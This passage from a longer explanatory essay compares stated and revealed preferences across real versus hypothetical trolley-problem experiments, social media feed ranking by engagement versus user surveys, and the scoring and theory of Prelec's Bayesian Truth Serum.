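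This was too strong, as several commentaries pointed out. Evans and Brandt (2019) noted that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the links differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said that the study had been far too small for that test. Only about 30 students left the real button alone, so there were few refusals for the ratings to predict. Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined each student's ratings of acting and of not acting into one score, and found a marginally significant link between that score and the real choice. Bostyn and Roets objected that the combined score discards information and assumes that both ratings matter equally. The criticism did not overturn the difference in average behaviour.

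Another problem is that students suspected the shock was fake. At the debriefing, they said they had been 55 per cent sure, on average, that no shock would come. Leaving out the 12 who were completely certain did not change the results, and most students said the choice had made them very uncomfortable. But a student who thinks the shock is probably fake still faces an easier decision than the one on paper.

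### Real shocks and real bonuses

Bostyn and a larger team later ran a version with human victims and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a painful shock and redirecting it to a third. Bostyn's essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* describes the procedure. Participants answered written dilemmas two weeks before coming to the laboratory. To redirect the shock, they had to go over to the third person, make eye contact and push a button attached to that person's shoulder.

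This time the written answers did predict what people did, "moderately" according to the research article, though Bostyn's essay calls the connection "very modest". The mouse study may therefore have missed a real link because it was too small. Even so, a person's written answers give only a rough idea of what they will do.

After watching the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. According to Bostyn, people's first decisions didn't help predict their second. This is possible even though most people didn't switch, because if 80 per cent of people redirect the shock each time, whatever they did before, 32 per cent will switch by chance.

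Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found some evidence that written answers can predict choices years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas online four or five years earlier. Their new choices decided which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. People who had made the utilitarian choice in every relevant earlier dilemma were 13 percentage points more likely to make it again when real bonuses were at stake. But in some of the new scenarios one track was empty, so participants could save the bonuses without anyone else losing one. When he counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and could have been due to chance. Losing a dollar is also a much smaller harm than a painful shock. Dickinson describes the results of the work with mice as mixed, and cites both Plunkett and Greene's commentary and a 2025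 replication by Bostyn's group.

### Lying, guessing wrong or facing a different choice

One explanation for the gap is that people misreport their values. Students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018). In the same article, Bostyn suggested that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. If so, anonymity or a reward for honesty should bring written answers closer to behaviour even if the scenario stays the same, but neither experiment tested this.

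The Cambridge results give some reason to doubt that people's stated choices differ from their real ones because they want to look kind. Meeting the other participant should strengthen that wish, yet people who had met them kept more of the imaginary money. FeldmanHall and colleagues also described the task to 88 other people and asked how future participants would behave. Seventy-four per cent predicted less harm when the choice was real than when it was imagined, but participants had done more harm when it was real. These 88 people were predicting what others would do, so they had less reason to flatter themselves.

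Another reading is that people mispredict their behaviour. FeldmanHall and colleagues connect their results with the "hot–cold empathy gap", the finding that people in a calm state underestimate how strongly emotion or temptation will affect them. Imaginary money is not very tempting, but the rule against hurting people is easy to remember. Similarly, a student reading about the mice may not foresee how hard it is to sit still while a timer counts down. To test this, researchers could pay people for accurate forecasts of their own choices, before and after practising the task. If these paid forecasts are wrong at first but improve with practice, people were probably mispredicting.

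A mismatch can occur without a lie or a mistake, because the ten written dilemmas in Ghent were about what was morally appropriate, while the imagined mouse experiment was about what the student would do. A student could sincerely think it wrong to shock the single mouse, correctly predict that she would do it anyway, and then do it.

The written and real situations may also differ in morally relevant ways. In the study with human victims, one participant thought the single person was "already unlucky to be sitting alone", while the other two had each other. Another didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim when fate had decided where people sat. A typical trolley problem leaves out such details. A participant who would sacrifice one person on paper but spares someone sitting alone in the laboratory may be applying the same values to different facts.

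Even two written versions of a dilemma can produce different judgements. Earlier studies had found that people judge a trolley dilemma differently depending on the role of the person who must decide. This effect reversed when Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the problem to a more familiar setting. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had compared imagined and real trolley choices before the mouse study. In some of their work, participants could take a donated meal from one child in a Ugandan orphanage so that five others would not lose theirs. More people did so than said they would act in a standard trolley problem. But *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* notes that the victims also differed, so realism may not be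 the reason.

Adding the missing details to a written scenario would show whether they matter, but not why. The Cambridge follow-up did something like this, and the extra detail may have either helped people foresee what they would do or given them new reasons. To tell these apart, a researcher could ask participants some days later whether they still accept the detail as a reason. Someone who spared the person sitting alone might well still accept it, but few people would say that hurting a stranger for 20 pounds is more acceptable when the money is real. So misprediction seems the best explanation of the Cambridge gap, while differences between the situations probably explain more of what happened with the human victims.

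### Why the act does not settle what someone values

What people wrote may reflect their values even when their behavior contradicts it. A volunteer who kept 12 pounds may sincerely believe that it is wrong to let someone suffer for money. His choice shows that the money influenced him more than that belief did on the day. To conclude that he values the money more, we would have to assume that people always act on what they value most, and the fact that people break resolutions gives us reason to doubt that.

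Other evidence can help to distinguish weakness from insincerity. Suppose the researchers had offered him the chance, a day earlier, to commit the whole 20 pounds to preventing the shocks. If he had accepted, he would have chosen in line with his stated value while the temptation was still distant, which would suggest weakness rather than insincerity. Regret afterwards would also suggest weakness, though less strongly, because people can easily express regret they don't feel. If he had declined the offer and felt no regret, there would be good reason to doubt his stated value.

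The mouse study contains some evidence that people mean what they write. The ratings didn't reliably predict who would press the button, but students who had rated sacrificing one to save several as more appropriate had fewer doubts about their choice and felt less uncomfortable with it. Among the students who pressed the button, those who had given higher ratings also pressed it sooner.

Even without temptation, an act can be a poor guide to the principle behind it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, list the assumptions needed to infer moral reasoning from a choice in a trolley dilemma: people reason only about consequences or about rules, each kind of reasoning always leads to the same choice, and nobody makes mistakes. If half the participants act and half don't, the two halves may hold different principles, or everyone may be choosing at random.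 Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that choosing to sacrifice one person doesn't show a utilitarian outlook, and that ordinary moral ideas explain people's answers better. Sen's objection to inferring values from choices thus also applies in moral psychology, including to yes-or-no answers on paper.

Written answers can also show how people judge others' choices, which matters even if the answers don't predict behaviour. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that few people ever face a choice like the trolley problem, but many judge those who do. Someone who keeps the money in the laboratory may still condemn a stranger for doing the same, and vote for laws that punish it.

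## What social media users click on and what they say they want

In the surveys about oil spills and electric shocks, the main worry was that people's answers might be unreliable, because the answers had no consequences for them. Critics of social media more often distrust what people do. A site with millions of users records nearly every click but seldom asks them questions, so it has to infer what they want mostly from their behaviour. Much of that behaviour is quick and habitual, which makes it a doubtful guide to what they value.

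### Ranking by predicted behaviour

Large social media sites typically choose posts for each user by predicting what that user will do with them. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as retweeting it, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A ranking algorithm of this kind scores a post by multiplying the predicted probability of each behaviour by a weight and adding up the results.

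*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 27. A photograph of a friend's baby has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.135, or about 0.24. A politician's insult has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.81, or 0.83. The insult ranks above the photograph, even if the user would reply only to condemn it.

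The ranking treats the reply as a sign that the user wants to see such posts. This is a weaker inference than Samuelson's, because his shopper had to pay for bundle A and give up bundle B. Someone who replies to an insult pays nothing and may not have considered what else she could read.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for them. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults through an online platform for paid studies. Participants had to visit Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets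 from the accounts each person followed.

Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The chronological tweets provided a comparison, because a person who follows angry people will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does.

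The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

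The algorithm also chose tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24), and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading its selection (−0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether users come back after seeing their rankings. Participants reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

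Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological ones, but they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so a company that looked only at behaviour would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political tweets.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated every tweet, including many they would ordinarily have scrolled past. The chronological feed doesn't purely reflect deliberate choices either, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, whereas an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram followed users for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking on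 how they felt about the other party.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the same answers. They scored each participant's roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than Twitter's selection, and more happiness.

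However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the timeline also had fewer tweets from the other side. A Democrat, for example, would see fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer attacks on Democrats, but about as many attacks on Republicans. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's. Participants may well have stated their preferences honestly, in which case a method that made everyone answer truthfully would still produce a one-sided feed.

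Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found the reverse for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not only by reflex.

The small pool of tweets may also have contributed, because Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement and the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. In another version, the researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score by favoring the less hostile one, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Ties are unavoidable with only three possible answers and about 20 tweets, and breaking them this way never replaced a tweet with one that the participant wanted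 less.

A site could also make better use of behaviour, because some actions match what people say better than others. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in late 2024, asked the users about their values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts users followed tended to post things that matched the users' own values (average correlation 0.30). Among those posts, the algorithm tended to favour ones that didn't (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore lead the algorithm to show her more of them.

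There is little evidence for that explanation. Only 6.8 per cent of the 961 actions the researchers could analyse, or about 65, were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. A person's values are also not the same as the posts they want to read, since someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to read about football.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

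*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that inferring what users want from their behaviour can harm them, even if the people running a site care only about users' happiness. The paper compares the site to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

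In the model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the site and gets an average value *v* from each post until she has had enough. After each post, she still wants more with probability *q*, so she wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. Each post also takes time that would be worth *W* to her elsewhere.

The impulsive self only reacts to the latest post. With probability *p*, the post is so compelling that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. Once the reflective self has had enough, moreishness keeps the user on the site for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. On average, then:

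- posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the site at all.

Suppose a woman wants ten posts on average (*q* = 0.9). Each is worth 2 points to her and takes a minute that she could have spent on something worth 1 point. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish and nothing else changes.

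| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.9, her sessions nearly double in length and she loses nine-tenths of the benefit. At 0.95 she would spend an average of 19 unwanted minutes to gain 10 points, so she stays away. An engineer who saw only session length would count every increase in *p* as an improvement until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a site can change only *p*, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

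Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the posts were interesting enough for her reflective self to want 19 of them, and not moreish at all, she would again view 19 posts, but her net benefit would be 19 instead of 1. The two sessions would look the same in the site's records. She can also be better off with more moreish posts if they are worth more to her. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also made each post worth 2.2 points instead of 2, her net benefit would rise from 10 to 11.

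To tell these cases apart, a site needs evidence besides viewing time. It could ask the woman how many posts she had wanted to see. If she says 10 and viewed 19, the 9 extra posts imply that *p* is about 0.9. The site could also interrupt users with a suggested break. If many leave at that point, they were probably no longer there by choice.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones. In the basic version of their model, a post is worth nothing once the reflective self has had enough. But someone who laughs at ten more videos at midnight may have enjoyed them, and may say she regrets it only because she thinks she should.

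### Whether the answers are aspirational

In surveys about their feeds, people may say they want serious news for the same reasons they overstate their charitable giving. Their answers would then describe the reader they would like to be, and a feed based on those answers might bore them.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To try to reduce the participants' wish to look good, the researchers asked them to build a feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable sources for this feed and rated it as more satisfying than one designed for engagement. Choosing for someone else gives people less reason to flatter themselves, but people also recommend things to others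 that they don't choose for themselves. The study excluded people who showed no gap, so it can't show how common the gap is.

A more direct test is to build people the feed they ask for and see whether they like it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, 29 per cent preferred the baseline feed and 23 per cent had no preference. When participants stated their wishes through a more structured manual method, they showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed, so how people are asked seems to matter.

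Companies can check whether survey answers predict what people do. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users rated how well a video they had just seen matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3 per cent of the matches that Meta's earlier rules had identified. Meta trained a model to predict the ratings and added its predictions to the video ranking. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and engagement by 5.2 per cent, and more users kept coming back.

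So these answers reflected more than aspiration. But people have little reason to lie about whether a video interests them, and a video can match someone's interests and still waste their time. Higher engagement is also the measure that Kleinberg and colleagues question. The rise in returning users is better evidence of benefit, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to visit.

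Another group at Meta had less success with a question closer to what people value: "Was this video worth your time?" In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues used past behaviour to predict whether people would return the next day, and were right 78 per cent of the time. Adding answers to that question made no difference to accuracy, and the question about interests barely helped. Asking people how likely they were to return for similar posts raised accuracy to 83 per cent.

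People who call a video a waste of time but come back the next day could be giving aspirational answers, or they could be truthfully describing a habit they regret. Treating their answers as wrong assumes that coming back shows what they value. Reviewers of hypothetical bias make a similar assumption when they treat the real payment as the true one.

Two experiments give some reason to doubt that people really want the provocative posts they disown in surveys. If they did, they should use a site less when it shows them fewer of these posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 X users saw over ten days. Those who saw less felt warmer towards the other party, and the change had no significant effect on likes or reposts. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce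 Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a similar result from a six-month trial with 9,386 users, three platforms and five alternative rankings. The rankings in both experiments followed the researchers' aims rather than each user's stated wishes, so neither experiment shows that survey answers are sincere.

Some sites now let users give the algorithm instructions. Instagram extended such controls to its main feed in June 2026, and in October Facebook began letting people add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. An instruction is better evidence of what a user wants than a survey answer, because she has to live with the feed she asks for. She also gives it before the next tempting post appears. If she keeps the setting for months, she probably meant it. But the company decides what she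 can ask for. Instagram users can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, according to Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

Australia's government is moving to make chronological feeds the default. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as a possible test case for other countries. Such a default would also change the feeds of people who never change their settings. If they resemble the participants in the Twitter audit, they will like the political posts in their feeds more and the other posts slightly less.

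## How the Bayesian Truth Serum scores answers

Most opinions, unlike a request for a different feed, can't be checked against what the person does next. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (*Science*, 2004), Prelec proposed comparing each person's answer with everyone else's answers and with the answers everyone predicted. Respondents score higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, people do best on average by answering truthfully, even if they know that few others agree with them.

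### Two questions and two scores

Each respondent chooses one answer from a list and predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. Suppose a firm asks 100 employees whether they have ever called in sick when they were well, and 30 say yes.

The first part of an employee's score, the information score, depends on the answer she gave. It is ln(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share of respondents who gave that answer and *y* is the geometric mean of the shares that respondents predicted for it. A geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so predictions of 10 and 40 per cent have a geometric mean of 20 per cent, where the ordinary average is 25. If the geometric means are 20 per cent for "yes" and 78 per cent for "no" (they need not add up to 100), the two answers score:

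- "yes": ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41
- "no": ln(0.70/0.78), or about −0.11

"Yes" earns more although most people said no. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would have had the opposite effect.

The second part, the prediction score, applies the logarithmic scoring rule to the employee's forecast of other people's answers. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores less. If 30 per cent answer "yes", someone who predicted 25 per cent scores 0.30 × ln(0.25/0.30) + 0.70 × ln(0.75/0.70), or about −0.01. Someone who predicted 5 per cent scores about −0.32.

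If *qₖ* is the share that a respondent predicts for answer *k*, and she gives answer *i*, her full score is:

ln(*xᵢ*/*yᵢ*) + α × Σ*ₖ* *xₖ* ln(*qₖ*/*xₖ*)

The sum runs over all the possible answers, and α is a positive number that sets how much forecasts count. When α is 1, the scores of the whole group add up to zero, and an employee who said yes and predicted 25 per cent scores about 0.40.

Prelec's method also lets the organiser work out, from the answers and forecasts together, what respondents believed about the distribution of answers before they consulted their own opinions. The related method of peer prediction assumes that she already knows this, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains.

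### One's own opinion as evidence

The method depends on people's tendency to think their own opinions and habits are common. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would agree, and those who refused estimated 33 per cent. The psychologists called this a false consensus because the two groups could not both be right. They thought it showed that people judge others too much by themselves.

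The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended the students in 1989. A student who agrees to wear the sign knows one student's decision, her own, and that is some evidence about what other students would do. Dawes (1999) later made the point in terms of correlation. The more common a trait is, the more likely any given person is to have it, so finding it in one person, even oneself, is evidence that it is common.

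Suppose that, before deciding, a student thinks the share of students who would agree to wear the sign is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If she then agrees, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, raises her estimate of that share from one half to two thirds. If she refuses, it falls to one third. The students' actual estimates, 62 and 33 per cent, are close to these figures. A large gap between the two groups therefore isn't proof of a mistake. The match doesn't show that the students reasoned this way, since they presumably already knew something about other students.

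People do seem to give their own answers too much weight, however. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire and what share of adults would agree. The students overestimated agreement more for statements they agreed with themselves. Neither a warning about this bias nor the correct figure after each estimate eliminated it. In another experiment, the students' own responses affected their estimates even when they had learned that 20 randomly chosen people all gave the same response. If 20 others agreed with a statement, the student who started with no idea of the share should estimate 96 per cent if she agreed too and 91 per cent if she didn't, so her own response should make little difference.

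Relying too much on one's own opinion is less of a problem for the truth serum than ignoring it would be. A respondent who agrees to wear the sign needs to expect people who refuse to give lower estimates of agreement than she does. That seems realistic, since the students in one of Krueger and Clement's experiments expected another person to show the same bias.

Prelec concluded from this that a person should expect others to underestimate how common that person's opinion is. The student who agreed expects 67 per cent of the others to agree as well and to estimate agreement at 67 per cent, as she does. But she expects the remaining 33 per cent to refuse and to estimate agreement at 33 per cent. She therefore expects the average estimate to be about 56 per cent, below the 67 per cent she expects to be true. In her view, "agree" is likely to be surprisingly common and "refuse" surprisingly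 rare.

The same holds for someone who knows she is in a minority. Suppose that either 5 or 25 per cent of people hold an unusual opinion, and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. By Bayes's rule, someone who holds the opinion should estimate its share at about 22 per cent, and someone who doesn't should estimate it at about 14 per cent. The holder expects people's estimates to average about 16 per cent, so she still expects her opinion to be more common than people predict.

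An honest answer may not get the higher score. In an example from the research blog Data Colada, 42 per cent of people had bought laundry detergent. On average, buyers thought that 69 per cent had, and non-buyers thought that 29 per cent had. If everyone had given their group's average estimate, "I bought some" would have had an information score of about +0.01 and "I didn't" about +0.15, so a buyer who lied would have scored higher than an honest one. But if 69 per cent had really bought detergent, as buyers believed, the scores would have been +0.27 and −0.26. Buyers therefore had good reason to expect a higher score for answering honestly.

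### A coin that is fair or always lands heads

Every belief is easy to calculate in Prelec's coin example. The coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads every time. Many people each privately see one toss, report heads or tails, and predict what share of the group will report each.

Someone who sees tails knows the coin is fair, so she predicts 50 per cent heads and 50 per cent tails. Someone who sees heads should think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it is fair. She therefore predicts 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 50, or about 83 per cent, heads and 17 per cent tails. If everyone is honest, the information scores are as follows.

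| | If the coin is fair | If it always lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| Share who report heads | 50% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for heads | 65% | 83% |
| Information score for "heads" | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| Share who report tails | 50% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for tails | 29% | 17% |
| Information score for "tails" | +0.55 | minus infinity |

Someone who saw tails knows that the first column applies. She expects +0.55 for an honest report and −0.26 for a lie.

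Someone who saw heads expects 2/3 × 0.18 + 1/3 × (−0.26), or about +0.04, for reporting heads. If she reports tails, she has a one-in-three chance of scoring +0.55 and a two-in-three chance of an unlimited loss, because nobody else would have given that answer. To avoid such losses, Prelec gave a formula for finite groups that smooths the frequencies and keeps every share above zero. Even with a loose limit on losses, reporting tails has a far worse expected score than reporting heads. If the organiser treats the share of tails as 1 per cent whenever it is lower, she loses 2.81 when the coin always lands heads, and her expected score for reporting tails is about −1.69.

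The person who saw tails expects a good reward for reporting it, because the observation is rare and very informative. The person who saw heads expects almost no reward for honesty, and is honest mainly because lying is risky.

### The theorem and why it holds

Prelec's theorem has three parts, all of which apply to very large groups.

1. For any positive α, honest answers and forecasts are a truthful equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.
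2. In this equilibrium, everyone's expected information score is at least zero, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher one.
3. If α is 1, the scores add up to zero, and each person's score is the logarithm of the probability that she gave to the true distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone.

The first part is easy to prove for forecasts. In a very large group, a respondent's forecast has almost no effect on her own information score, and under the logarithmic rule her expected forecast score is highest when she forecasts what she expects.

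The proof for answers shows that choosing an answer amounts to making a forecast about the group, which the method scores with the logarithmic rule. Suppose Anna holds opinion *j* and is considering answer *i*. Let ω be the true distribution of opinions, in which a share ω*ᵢ* of people hold opinion *i*. Everyone else is honest, so the share who give answer *i* is also ω*ᵢ*.

1. Because *yᵢ* is a geometric mean, Anna's information score is the average of ln(ω*ᵢ*/forecast) over everyone's forecasts for answer *i*. It is therefore enough to look at one other respondent. Suppose Ben holds opinion *k*. His honest forecast is *P*(*i* | *k*), the probability that another person holds *i* given that he holds *k*.
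2. By Bayes's rule, ω*ᵢ*/*P*(*i* | *k*) = *P*(ω | *k*, *i*)/*P*(ω | *k*). The right-hand side is the factor by which Ben's confidence in the true distribution would change if he learned that one more person held opinion *i*.
3. The comparison with Ben therefore gives Anna ln *P*(ω | *k*, *i*) − ln *P*(ω | *k*). Her answer doesn't affect the second term. The first term is the logarithmic score of a forecast about ω, and her choice of *i* determines which forecast it is.
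4. If Ben holds *k*, Anna's real belief about ω is *P*(ω | *k*, *j*), because she knows her own opinion. The logarithmic rule gives the highest expected score to the forecast that matches her real belief, so her best choice of *i* is *j*. This is true whatever opinion Ben holds.

The coin example can be used to work through these steps. Suppose Anna saw tails and reports it. Ben is equally likely to have seen heads or tails. If he saw heads, he thinks the probability of a fair coin is 1/3. Learning that someone had seen tails would raise that probability to 1, so Anna scores ln 3, or 1.10. If Ben also saw tails, he is already certain that the coin is fair, and Anna scores zero. Her average is 0.55, as in the table. If she had reported heads instead, a report of heads would lower Ben's probability of a fair coin from 1/3 to 1/5 if he saw heads, and she would score ln 0.6, or −0.51. She would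 still score zero if he saw tails, so her average would be −0.26.

The second part of the theorem follows from the same reasoning. An honest respondent's expected information score is the average amount another person would learn about the group from her opinion, which can't be less than zero. If people agree to disguise their opinions, others can't learn more from their answers than they would have from the opinions themselves. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) uses this idea in a simpler proof, based on the general result that processing a signal can't add information to it.

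Respondents could also score as well as they would by being honest if they all agreed to swap their answers. If everyone who saw heads reports tails, everyone who saw tails reports heads, and they all adjust their forecasts to match, the scores stay the same, because the formula depends on the numbers and not on what the answers mean. In *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, Prelec (2019) describes the truthful equilibrium as unique apart from such swaps. A swap would be hard to organise among strangers in a survey. They could more easily all give and predict the same respectable answer, but their information scores would then be zero, because the answer would be no more common than predicted.

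Whether the group as a whole would lose by colluding depends on α. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) shows that the total of everyone's scores is always (1 − α) times the total of their information scores. When α is 1, the total is zero whether people are honest or not. An organiser who worries about collusion could therefore set α below 1, so that an honest group earns more than a colluding one.

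The third part of the theorem makes it possible to interpret a person's score. If the coin is fair, someone who saw tails gave the truth a probability of 1, and someone who saw heads gave it a probability of 1/3. The logarithms of these probabilities are 0 and −1.10. Adding 0.55 to both makes them average to zero and gives total scores of +0.55 for tails and −0.55 for heads. Equivalently, according to Prelec's later account, an opinion scores well if it is more common than people expected before they consulted their own opinions. Before seeing a toss, everyone would have expected 25 per cent of the group to see tails, but if the coin is fair, 50 per cent do.

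The score therefore gives some indication of how well a person's opinion helped her predict the group, and Prelec and colleagues later used a related idea to identify correct answers as the surprisingly popular ones. A person's best option may be to answer honestly even when she expects to lose money by it. Someone who saw heads, for example, expects a total score of about −0.18, so she would do better to skip the survey if it were voluntary and paid no fixed fee.

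### What respondents have to believe

The proof requires a group so large that no single answer affects the shares. In a smaller group, honesty may not be the best choice. The required size depends on respondents' prior beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a three-respondent example by the computer scientists Jens Witkowski and David Parkes in which honesty is not an equilibrium. Witkowski, Parkes and others have since designed variants for small groups.

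The proof also requires a common prior, which means that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differs only in their own opinion. This is unlikely to be true of real people. Suppose one of the firm's employees has seen confidential records suggesting that 30 per cent of the staff have called in sick when they were well, and she knows that her colleagues will predict about 20 per cent. She expects "yes" to score +0.41, so she would score best by saying yes whether or not she has ever done it. Most respondents don't have such records, but people with many friends at work may know more than others about how common the behaviour is.

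Another assumption is impersonal updating, which means that people who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else, and people with different opinions draw different conclusions. If Anna and Ben both say they are happy with their marriages, they must draw the same estimate from that opinion of how many other people are happy with theirs.

Each respondent must also expect the others to be honest. This may be the least realistic assumption for sensitive questions, because people use the method when they suspect that respondents will lie. Suppose 30 per cent of the staff have called in sick when well and everyone predicts that 30 per cent will answer "yes", but only a third of those who did it admit it. "Yes" then scores ln(0.10/0.30), or −1.10, and "no" scores ln(0.90/0.70), or +0.25. An honest person who had called in sick when well and expected these scores would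 have a good reason to lie as well.

The employees predicted their colleagues' behaviour, but the method needs predictions of their answers. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honesty can still earn the best score in a large group where a fixed fraction of people give one particular answer whatever they think, if everyone's predictions allow for this. Otherwise, the insincere answer appears surprisingly common and is rewarded. Respondents therefore need some idea of how much the others will lie, and an organiser should at least ask them to predict answers rather than behaviour.

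Finally, respondents must care only about their scores. An employee who thinks an honest "yes" could get her fired won't say it for a few extra cents. The organiser can pay more for each point or promise anonymity, but the theorem doesn't cover how much would be enough.

Even when all these assumptions hold, honesty is best only on average over the distributions that a respondent thinks possible. Mytsyk and colleagues give an example in which people's opinions barely affect their forecasts, so everyone predicts roughly 50 per cent for each of two answers. If 90 per cent of people hold one opinion, a respondent who gives that answer regardless of her own opinion scores 0.59, while one who answers honestly averages 0.37 because she has a one-in-ten chance of holding the other opinion. If only 10 per cent hold it, always giving that answer scores −1.61, and honesty still averages 0.37. A respondent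 who can't tell which case she is in therefore does better on average by being honest.

### When honesty earns little, or less than a lie

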